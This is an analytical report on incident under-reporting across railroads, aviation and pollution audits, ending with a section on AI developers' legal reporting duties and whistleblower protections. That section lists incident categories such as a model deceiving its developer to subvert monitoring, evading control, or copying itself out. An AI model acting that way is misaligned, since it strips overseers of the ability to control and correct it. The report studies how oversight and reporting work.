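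At the three sites with data, the railroads did not know about 56% of the 1,630 cases until someone reported them. These included many cases of speeding and near collisions. Some remedies were simple. Crews at three of the sites had trouble reading the paperwork that listed speed limits, so the railroads redesigned it. One site found that lorries emptying a rubbish container were blocking a track, and moved the container.

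The evidence that the scheme prevented derailments is weaker. Site 1 has the most convincing result, because Ranney and colleagues adjusted for the number of cars handled and could compare the yard with a similar location outside the scheme. But another large safety program began there in about the second year and could have contributed to the improvement.

Site 2 had no comparison location, so the evaluators compared months when the scheme was busy with earlier years and with less busy months, which is a sensible approach. After allowing for heavier snow in the later years, they estimated that derailments had fallen by nearly half. In a similar comparison, injuries were 18% lower in the busy period. However, members of the site's own review team helped choose the remedies that might have had an effect on injuries, and so helped decide which months counted as busy. If they believed in the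 scheme, they may have favoured it without meaning to.

At Site 3 disciplinary hearings fell by 39%, which saved the railroad an estimated $890,000. This drop is weak evidence of better safety, because the scheme waives discipline for many of the events that used to lead to hearings. At Site 4 derailments fell by about a third, but they fell further in parts of the railroad where nobody could use the scheme. Without that comparison, the fall at Site 4 would have looked like a success.

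### The site with the most reports

Site 4 received about three times as many reports per eligible employee as any other site but achieved the least with them. Some of its workers treated the scheme as a way to avoid punishment and wrote too little for the review team to work out what had gone wrong. The railroad had also introduced a stricter discipline policy. In several disputes over whether the scheme covered an event, managers disciplined the person who had reported it, and one reporter lost six months' work.

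The disputes made workers less willing to give details. By the final survey, staff at Site 4 were less willing to use the scheme than before, while staff at Sites 1 and 2 were more willing. Union members at the other three sites helped carry out remedies, for example by training colleagues, but at Site 4 they left this to managers.

The evaluators judged that the outside body receiving Site 4's reports, NASA or the statistics bureau, did its job well, so it was not the problem. The promise of immunity was enough to get people to submit reports, but not to get them to explain themselves after they had seen a colleague punished.

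### What confidentiality costs

Multer, Safar and colleagues examined the scheme in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (2024), by which time NASA was the only recipient of reports. They held discussions with staff at five railroads, surveyed employees and managers, and reviewed 232 remedies. They considered delays in processing reports a significant weakness. A report took between 30 and 90 days to reach the review team, because NASA held each one for at least 30 days to make it harder to guess who had written it. For part of that time, NASA waited to see whether anyone else reported the same event.

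NASA can warn a railroad about an urgent hazard sooner, but that can still take up to five days. A worker who phones a supervisor about a crossing gate stuck open can have it repaired the same afternoon. NASA shortened some of its waiting periods in 2024 but could not say how much time this had saved.

To protect reporters' identities, NASA's analysts have sometimes removed details that the review team needed, such as the location. NASA now gives the team a separate key to some of these details. Many reports also lack detail when they arrive, and only 50% to 60% of employees respond when NASA calls for more information. Some don't recognise the number, and others doubt that the call is confidential.

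Metro-North, a commuter railroad in the New York area, found a way around this for events that managers already knew about. Its review team invites the employee to a confidential interview, which managers on the team attend but union members conduct. The program's manager at the railroad told Multer and colleagues that the team had produced full risk analyses from reports that began as a single sentence. This was one manager's view of their own program, but it suggests that employees may talk openly in front of their employer if the union asks the questions.

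Workers also need to learn what happened to their reports. Evaluators found that too little information reached the workforce at all four original sites, and some employees could not name any change that came from the scheme. The Metro-North manager said that for a long time "people really never saw anything coming out of C3RS". The railroad now publishes its reports, without names, on a dashboard open to all its employees.

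None of this shows whether the scheme prevents accidents. FRA found that participating railroads sometimes had lower accident rates than others, but not consistently from year to year. Railroads chose whether to join, and most of those that did join did not formally track the remedies they adopted. About 44% of the 232 remedies changed procedures, training or organisation, and 16% changed equipment or physical design. Changes of the first kind are usually quicker and easier to make, but a revised procedure works only if people follow it.

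The evaluators recommended that FRA explore the airlines' ASAP model, under which reports would go straight to the railroad. The railroad would receive them sooner and could question the person who wrote them. The evaluators thought it would be hard to build enough trust for employees to agree, and Site 4's experience supports that view.

### The freight railroads' objections

Both freight railroads left after the original trial, and both passenger railroads stayed. Site 4's managers wanted each crew member to file a report to receive immunity, because they hoped for fuller accounts. The national unions refused, and the two sides could not agree on new terms.

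Sending reports to an outside body can put off a firm even if it reassures the workforce. Site 1 left the scheme even though its managers and workers thought it had succeeded. They worried that NASA would not protect the railroad's identity as well as the statistics bureau had, and that the public would recognise the railroad in the national database FRA was planning. FRA would not renew the waiver unless the railroad took part in that database. Site 1 later used some of the same ideas in an internal program without waivers.

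In March 2023, a month after a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, all the large freight railroads promised to join. They already had their own safety hotlines, which could pass a worker's concern straight to someone able to act on it. Talks stalled over discipline because the railroads did not want to give immunity to a worker who repeatedly made and reported the same mistake. The unions replied that workers would not report their own mistakes if managers could punish them for it, and that many feared retaliation for using a company hotline.

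The trial gives some support to each side. In 44% of the cases at three sites, the railroad already knew about the event, so the report added only an explanation. Waiving discipline for those events could let a careless worker avoid punishment in return for little information, especially if the report had as little detail as many at Site 4. But without the reports, the railroads would not have known about the other 56% and could not have disciplined anyone for them. Workers would probably not have reported many of these to a hotline if doing so had put their jobs at risk.

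ASRS offers a precedent for a compromise, since the FAA does not waive the penalty for a pilot with a recent violation. According to Multer and colleagues, one large freight railroad has tried something similar by limiting how many reports an employee can make about events the railroad already knows of. Another proposed trial would cover dispatchers. Because their work is recorded electronically, the employer would know about nearly every event, so immunity would be a much larger concession.

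The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) gives the first detailed account of a large freight railroad's new trial. Engineers and conductors at three terminals could submit reports for a planned 12 months, later extended to about 18. Each terminal had its own review team, whose local knowledge helped it understand even reports with little detail. The railroad's safety department did much of the organising.

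Workers still had little trust in the scheme. They doubted that it would protect them, and the short trial may have reminded them of earlier safety programs that the railroad had dropped after a year. The introductory training lasted two days and took place in crew rooms between jobs, so anyone absent on those days missed it. The teams also did not share what they learned. One replaced some outdated terminology at its own terminal but did not suggest that other terminals do the same, though it thought they probably had the same problem.

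The evaluators gathered their evidence during the first nine months, when employees had seen few colleagues report safely. They were trying to improve the trial while it ran and did not measure its effect on accidents, so their findings do not show whether the scheme works on large freight railroads. They did find that it had reached little of the industry's workforce three years after the railroads' promise. Elsewhere the scheme had spread widely. Three railroads took part in 2014, 23 in August 2022 according to GAO, and 25 in December 2024, though many of the later ones were small.

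The scheme received fewer reports in 2023 than in 2018, even though more railroads were taking part. Reports fell by 64% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic cut train services and many experienced employees left. Staff turnover causes problems in ordinary years too, because new workers may never hear about the scheme and new managers may not see the point of it. One railroad withdrew during the 2024 evaluation after its senior managers changed.

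### Confidential or anonymous

In all these schemes, the body that receives a report knows who sent it, at least for a time. An anonymous scheme would remove the risk that someone leaks the reporter's name, but it would also make immunity difficult to offer. A pilot can claim protection from the FAA because NASA returns a strip with her name on it. If she had reported anonymously, she would have no simple way to prove that she had reported.

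Anonymity also makes follow-up difficult. CIRAS, a confidential reporting service for Britain's railways, depends on staying in contact with the worker who made the report. Its staff interview the worker, send the company an account without the worker's name, and pass the company's answer back. An anonymous caller would have to ring again to find out what the company had said, and might never do so.

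A confidential recipient can also identify duplicate reports more reliably. If three members of a train crew report the same near collision, the recipient can check that they worked the same shift and combine their reports into one account. Three anonymous notes that differ about the time and the speed might describe one event or two. Knowing who sent a report also helps the recipient detect false ones, by confirming that the person works for the railroad and asking questions that might expose an invented story. These checks do not rule out an honest mistake or a lie by someone who was there.

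An outside body that knows a reporter's name holds a record that someone might demand to see. In the railroad scheme, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics relied on a 2002 law that protects information collected for statistics, so it could keep the original reports and return to them later. NASA, the other recipient, doubted that the law applied to voluntary reports and destroyed the originals after removing the names. Destroying them gives stronger protection against a leak, but nobody can go back to them with a new question.

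The statistics bureau uses the same law to run SafeOCS, which collects reports of near misses and equipment failures on US offshore oil and gas platforms. The companies that operate the platforms submit many of the reports themselves, and the bureau keeps their identities from the offshore safety regulator. This may make companies more candid, but it does not help with events that their staff never reported to them. Reports to an outside body bypass the employer only if workers can send them directly.

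At very small railroads, as at small aviation firms, the details of a report may reveal who wrote it. The Federal Railroad Administration's *C3RS Demonstration with SLSI* (2024) describes one response, in which the Short Line Safety Institute, an outside organisation, analyses the reports in place of a team from the railroad. The institute shares its results with all the participating small railroads in a newsletter, so employers can learn from the reports without having to see them.

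### How much the recipient matters

More than the recipient changed in each of these cases. ATSAP gave controllers a new place to report, along with a new agreement with their union, different rules on punishment and committees that could fix problems. The large increase in reports shows that some combination of these changes mattered more to controllers than NASA's independence, but not which changes mattered. Danish controllers also reported far more to investigators at their own employer after Parliament gave them immunity and made reporting compulsory.

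All four sites in the railroad trial had an outside recipient for reports and promised immunity, yet their reporting rates varied about sevenfold, from 0.45 to 3.10 reports a month per 100 employees. The least was learned at the site with the most reports, which differed from the others in how managers handled disputes and whether the union helped with the remedies. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only four sites and the evaluators knew the results when they rated how well each had run the scheme. The airlines' programs lapsed for similar reasons, without any change in who received the reports.

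Immunity and union involvement therefore probably affect how much people report more than who receives the reports does, and they also affect how much detail people give. Feedback may help keep people reporting, but the evidence is mostly what employees and managers told evaluators. The recipient matters more when an employer's promise is not believable, and for work that no single employer can do, such as matching a pilot's account with a controller's. An outside body also gives people an alternative when the employer's scheme lapses or they do not trust it, as may have been true of some of the controllers who sent those 56 reports to NASA in 2011.

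## Checking reports against other evidence

A report to NASA, like a report to an employer, exists only if somebody decides to write it. A firm or a regulator can look for unreported incidents by comparing the reports with evidence that is produced anyway, such as aircraft recordings of speed and height, compensation claims from injured people, and repair shop invoices.

### How flight data monitoring works

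Airlines once analysed flight recordings mainly after a crash, but with flight data monitoring, which American airlines call Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), they also analyse recordings of ordinary flights. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997) describes the process. Staff regularly collect data from a recorder on the aircraft, and software checks each flight for 40 to 80 predefined events, such as a steep descent towards the runway. If a measurement passes the airline's limit, the software flags an "exceedance", and a team then decides whether it was real and looks for the cause.

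Some exceedances are false alarms. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), a guide for airlines, gives the example of an aircraft that seems to have strayed from the radio beam marking its runway when the crew is moving across to land on a parallel runway.

Patterns across many flights are often more useful than a single exceedance. One airline found that its aircraft descended too fast much more often on the approach to one runway than elsewhere. It concluded that air traffic control had set the approach too high, and it showed its findings to the FAA, which then had the approach changed.

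Only four US airlines and about 33 foreign ones had such programs in 1997. PRIA's *Pilots' Data Dashboards Get FAA Green Light* (2026), a summary of an FAA notice, reports that 57 air carriers are in the FAA's program and 12 more are expected to join. The program is still voluntary.

### What crews leave out

Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, in *Accidents*, matched flight data with pilots' reports at a major European airline. The airline's software flagged 3,702 events in 123,140 flights between June 2019 and May 2021. Crews had filed a report on 398 of them, or about 11%.

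| What the event could lead to | Events flagged | Events with a crew report | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the runway | 2,327 | 101 | 4.3% |
| Loss of control in flight | 895 | 149 | 16.6% |
| Flying into the ground | 307 | 55 | 17.9% |
| Mid-air collision | 173 | 93 | 53.8% |

The flight data contained about 13 times as many runway events as mid-air events, and the runway events also had the highest average severity scores. An airline that relied on these crew reports would have thought the two were about equally common.

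Crews could choose whether to report most of these events, so the other 89% were not all breaches of a reporting rule. They did have to report instructions from the collision-avoidance system, which made up about half of the mid-air events before the pandemic. Those instructions are also hard to miss, whereas a crew busy with a landing may not notice a slightly fast approach. Still, crews reported only 20% of the events with severity scores of 75 or more, so the unreported events were not just trivial deviations.

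Nichanian and colleagues knew whether a report existed but not what it contained. They also started from the flight data, so their figures exclude events that crews reported but the software did not flag.

Long-haul crews reported 15.9% of their events and short-haul crews 9.6%. The study treats this difference as not statistically significant, but with more than 3,000 short-haul events and nearly 700 long-haul ones, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. Haslbeck, Schmidt-Moll and Schubert (2015) suggest one possible reason in *Pilots' Willingness to Report Aviation Incidents*. They surveyed 86 pilots at another time and found that short-haul pilots' main reason for not reporting was complicated, time-consuming software, while long-haul pilots more often blamed negative feedback from their superiors.

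The same survey asked pilots how many events of 35 kinds they had experienced in the past year and how many they had reported. They had not reported 97% to 99% of the unstable approaches they continued to a landing, depending on whether the count included events the crew had fully dealt with. For hard landings, the unreported share ranged from none of four to 77% of 17. Like NASA's telephone survey of pilots, this one relied on memory and could count the same event twice. But the high figure for unstable approaches, which can end with the aircraft leaving the runway, fits the flight data.

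### What a recording cannot explain

Flight data show what happened to the aircraft, and pilots' reports are more likely to explain why. After a hard landing, for example, the recording gives the force of the impact, which helps engineers decide whether to inspect the aircraft for damage. The recording does not show whether the pilot was tired or had misunderstood a colleague.

NBAA (2019), the trade association for American business aviation, describes an operator that saw more reports of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. The operator had recently bought new types of aircraft and suspected that crews were unfamiliar with them, but its investigation found poor communication between crew members. Altitude recordings alone could have supported either explanation. The operator retrained all its crews, and the deviations soon began to decline.

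Software also finds only the events it is programmed to detect. The pilots in Haslbeck's survey described fatigue, disruptive passengers and pressure to leave on time, and limits on speed or descent rate would not reveal any of these. The airline normally sets the limits itself, so it can reduce the number of exceedances by loosening them. An AI developer that monitors its own logs could do the same.

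### Who may see the data

Pilots feared that their employers would use the recordings to punish them. Airlines therefore signed agreements with the pilots' unions in which they generally promised to remove identifying details, usually within seven days, and not to use the data for discipline. Until those details are removed, a "gatekeeper", typically a captain chosen by the union, can find out who was flying. The airline needs the gatekeeper's consent to ask a pilot about an event, and the gatekeeper normally does the asking.

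Airlines and pilots also said they would leave the program without protection from the regulator. FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from approved programs to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, an airline must send the FAA summary statistics and tell it about any corrective action. If the two disagree about whether a problem needs correcting, the FAA can withdraw its approval, but it cannot use the data already collected to punish the airline.

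These terms probably made the programs possible, but they also make the programs less useful as a check on the airline. The airline keeps the data from individual flights and can use it to find events its pilots did not report. Because the FAA receives only summaries, it cannot use them to identify events the airline did not report to it.

### How many cases an auditor must check

Most industries have nothing like a flight recorder, so regulators and firms rely more on audits of written files. An auditor usually cannot read every file, and a small sample can easily miss a rare error.

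Suppose that a firm has a large pool of cases it decided not to report, and that it was wrong about a share q of them. If the auditor picks a case at random, the probability that the firm classified it correctly is 1 − q. The probability that all n cases in a sample are correct is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − q)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the auditor needs this probability to be no higher than 0.05. Solving for n gives

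n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the auditor rounds the answer up.

| Share of cases that are wrong | Cases the auditor must check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of randomly chosen cases a checker needs to review for a 95% chance of finding at least one error is roughly three divided by the error rate, so an error that is a tenth as common takes about ten times as many checks to find. A small pool needs a smaller sample. If a firm has only 40 unreported cases and four are wrong, checking 21 of them is enough.

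The formula also shows that a sample with no errors may prove little. GAO's 24 error-free files at the Chicago and North Western railroad ruled out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 12%. The estimate can also be imprecise when a sample does contain an error, since one error in 29 cases is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every error. If 10% of cases are wrong, an auditor who recognises only half of the errors needs to check 59 cases instead of 29. A larger sample will not help if the files contain no visible error, for example when a manager has steered an injured worker towards first aid. Random sampling also gives serious and minor cases the same chance of being checked, so it makes sense to check every serious case and sample only the rest.

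### Events that never reached the list

An auditor cannot find missing incidents by sampling a firm's incident list, or even by reading all of it. The auditor has to start from an outside record, as researchers do when they measure under-reporting.

The workplace studies used compensation claims in this way. Payroll records show who missed a week of work or moved to light duties, and might have revealed some of the missing injuries at Network Rail's contractors. Customer complaints are another check, since they come from people who do not depend on the firm for a job. The formula for sample sizes also applies here. If an auditor picks 299 compensation claims at random and finds them all in the firm's records, it is unlikely that more than 1% of the claims are missing.

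Repair records can reveal events in which nobody was hurt. Honeywell makes a device that warns pilots to "pull up" when their aircraft is dangerously close to the ground, and it collects the stored data when customers return a device for service, upgrade or repair. 50SkyShades' *Hazardous Airliner Landings Are Rare, Data Show, but Pilot Reporting Lags*, which reprints a 2015 Wall Street Journal story, reports that in nearly 24.4 million flights between 2000 and 2015, Honeywell found 224 approaches on which the aircraft descended too early and set off the warning. Pilots and air traffic controllers had not reported most of them. A Honeywell safety expert said most pilots did not know the data existed.

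Honeywell had kept these findings private, partly to avoid antagonising pilots' unions. A regulator can therefore use an outside record only if it knows the record exists and can get access to it. Power companies may hold similar evidence, because they have to mend a line after an aircraft hits it. Haslbeck and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that 40% of such collisions went unreported.

Outside records have gaps of their own, and most near misses lead to no claim, absence or repair.

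### The auditors of Gujarat

An auditor may also have reasons not to find problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. On paper the safeguards are strong, because an auditor can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its certificate for a false report.

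Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), where ordinary plants reported paying about 24,000.
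- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Duflo and colleagues call these "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

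The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some of these plants, without telling the auditors that they might. Auditors had reported 7% of the plants above the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but 59% were above it in the backchecks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

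Some auditors had probably not measured anything. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, far more than most plants were paying.

The four changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' readings for particulate matter were just below the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings.

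About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator punished them most severely. Yet auditors under the new system had been reporting higher pollution than those under the old one, so anyone who compared only their reports would have concluded that the reform had made pollution worse. People can misread a rising count of incidents in the same way.

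### Which change made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They found some evidence that pay for accuracy helped in the second year, but that evidence did not come from a randomized comparison.

They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without backchecks would let an auditor keep the money and invent the readings. Backchecks would have little effect if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. The pay figures support part of this argument. Doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average, so the higher fee alone did not give the average auditor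 a reason to be honest.

### From chimneys to incidents

The conflict of interest in Gujarat also exists in incident reporting. Honda paid the law firm that audited its missing reports, and the Belt Railway's plan assigns the yearly audit to the company's own general counsel. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that a regulator should be wary of such audits, and it supports having the regulator choose the auditors, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their work.

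It is much weaker evidence about how many missing incidents such a reform would recover, because nobody can repeat an accident the way a college can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure it again. A second auditor could reread the file, interview the same people and check whether the firm classified the event correctly. That would test the accuracy of the records on file, but it would not reveal incidents missing from them.

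In Gujarat, the new system made audits more truthful, but there is no clear sign that it made the data more complete. In the first year, 70% of the plants under the new system submitted an audit, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the plants that didn't submit an audit may not have needed one.

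The regulator in Gujarat also acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants that later submitted audits. More truthful reports may not change firms' behaviour much where the regulator rarely penalises anyone.

### Costs and coverage

The table compares the checks by cost and by the steps they cover between an event and the regulator's database.

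| Check | Cost | Steps it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data monitoring | About $759,000 a year for 50 aircraft, by a 1997 estimate | Noticing predefined events; reporting, if the airline matches the data with crew reports |
| Sampling the firm's own files | Staff time for 29 files if 10% are wrong, or 299 if 1% are | Recording and forwarding |
| Comparison with claims, repairs, payroll or complaints | Access to the records and time to match them | Reporting, recording and forwarding; sometimes noticing |
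| Auditors assigned and paid centrally | In Gujarat, 45,000 rupees an audit instead of about 24,000, plus the backchecks | No extra step, but more truthful results from whatever the auditor examines |

Flight data monitoring may pay for itself. The FAA's contractor estimated that an airline with 50 aircraft would save $1.65 million a year, although GAO could not verify the figures. About 90% of that was savings on fuel and engine maintenance, and the rest was based on an assumption that monitoring would cut the cost of accidents by 1%. For an airline with 15 aircraft, the estimated net saving was only $11,800 a year, so a small operator would have little financial reason to take part.

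The other checks rarely bring a firm such savings, so a regulator will usually have to require them or pay for them. If the regulator has a small budget and is worried that serious injuries are missing from the reports, comparing the reports with outside records is the best use of its money, because such injuries usually lead to a claim, a hospital bill or an absence. Expert review of charts, as in the hospital studies, takes more work but can also find harm that staff did not recognise. The regulator still depends on someone being willing to report a near miss that left no recording and cost nobody any money.

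## Reporting duties and internal channels at AI developers

A company that runs AI models on its own computers can log nearly everything those models do. For most of the industry's history, such companies had no specific legal duty to tell anyone what they found in the logs. The European Union introduced a reporting duty for the most capable models in August 2025, and California followed in January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2026, six American companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on how they would check their own models.

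### Deadlines, recipients and fines

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks.

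The state columns in the table come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. The EU column combines the AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act.

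| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | No duty to report to government |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | None |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A committee of the company's board |
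| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Officials must protect trade secrets | Left to the companies |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
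| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028, covering the framework | No routine audit; the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | By an auditor or evaluator the company works with |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Signed 29 September 2026 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

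*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the 72-hour deadline among the main differences from California's law. The event that starts the clock may matter as much. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, but the law does not define "discovering". A developer that investigates for two months before concluding that an incident occurred could argue that it discovered the incident only then. Illinois makes that argument harder by starting the clock when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. New York uses the same test but adds a second starting point, when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and does not specify which one applies if they differ.

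Reports written within 72 hours will often be incomplete, as railroad supervisors' first damage estimates were. Yet under all three laws, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but does not have to. The EU code, by contrast, requires signatories to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to require follow-up reports.

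The state fines are small for large frontier developers, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of each one's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the state laws set no fine for failing to do so.

### The accord and the federal draft

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord, released on 29 September 2026, that Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text at length, each company promised four layers of control: to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and report the results to an independent board committee.

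The promised monitoring covers more than the state laws do. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", however little damage results. But the information goes no further than each company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both pass an audit while meeting quite different standards.

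Congress may replace the state duties with federal ones. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. The draft would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators and undergo outside audits twice a year. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

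### Which events count

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
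- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three require actual harm, so they exclude near misses. If a thief copies the weights of a leading model and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer has no duty to report the theft under these laws. The developer also has no duty to report if a model breaks into another company's server, does $10 million of damage and is shut down, unless the model also deceived its developer or the damage came from a catastrophic risk.

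Deception is the only kind of near miss the definition covers. The wording requires the model to use deceptive techniques "to subvert" the controls but doesn't require it to succeed, so a blocked attempt can count if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and a company that trusts its safeguards could reasonably conclude that an attempt they stopped did not increase the risk much. The definition also sensibly excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, because otherwise the developers that tested most thoroughly would have the most incidents to report.

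The reporting duty covers incidents involving a developer's internal use of its models. The states must ask on their reporting forms whether an incident was associated with internal use, and the definition of an incident is not limited to models on sale. It is less clear whether the duty covers incidents during training. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer might argue that a model halfway through its first training run does not yet qualify. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer might include a worrying event that fell short of an incident, but the laws do not require it to.

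The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader on harm. It covers a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of the developer's control. Signatories must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. The code calls for data on near misses only as background to a serious incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

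The state definitions are so narrow that a developer could have troubling incidents all year without having to report any of them. Hospitals that defined harm narrowly were in a similar position. One remedy, proposed by the Future Society in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), is to let companies report near misses voluntarily.

California's first public summary of reported incidents is not due until 1 January 2027. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All three will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers will not be able to compare developers' records.

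### Protection for employees in California and Illinois

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining about broad confidentiality agreements. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

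SB 53 addresses part of this complaint. A developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the danger breaks any law. It also may not prevent such a disclosure by contract. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the information and takes it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists. A contract like the one Kokotajlo refused could still restrict public criticism, unless another law forbade that.

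The main weakness of SB 53 is that it defines covered employees as only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who notices something alarming while maintaining the training cluster may not. The definition also does not mention contractors or former employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report legal violations, including violations of SB 53.

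Like an American railroad worker, an employee who sues need only show that her disclosure contributed to her punishment, and the developer must then justify it. A court can order the developer to pay her legal fees. It can also suspend the punishment during the case, but must consider whether her treatment would deter her colleagues when deciding whether to do so.

This burden of proof matters because the reasons for a dismissal are often disputed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for misconduct, which she denies, and not because of her objections. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts which is right, and colleagues who are unsure may keep quiet.

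Large developers in California must also let covered employees report dangers and violations to the company anonymously. The company has to give each reporter a monthly update on its investigation, so it needs a way to message someone it cannot identify. If the reporter can reply, the company can also ask follow-up questions, which is often impossible with anonymous reports. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The law does not specify who investigates.

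Illinois copied California's internal channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, and it added its emergency agency to the list of people an employee may safely tell. It left California's rule on the burden of proof out of that part of the act. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against people who disclose violations in good faith. The act's confidentiality rules seem to contain a drafting error. They exempt employee reports made under Section 30 from public-records requests, but the employee protections are in Section 20, and Section 30 does not concern reports. This could leave employees unsure whether their reports would stay private.

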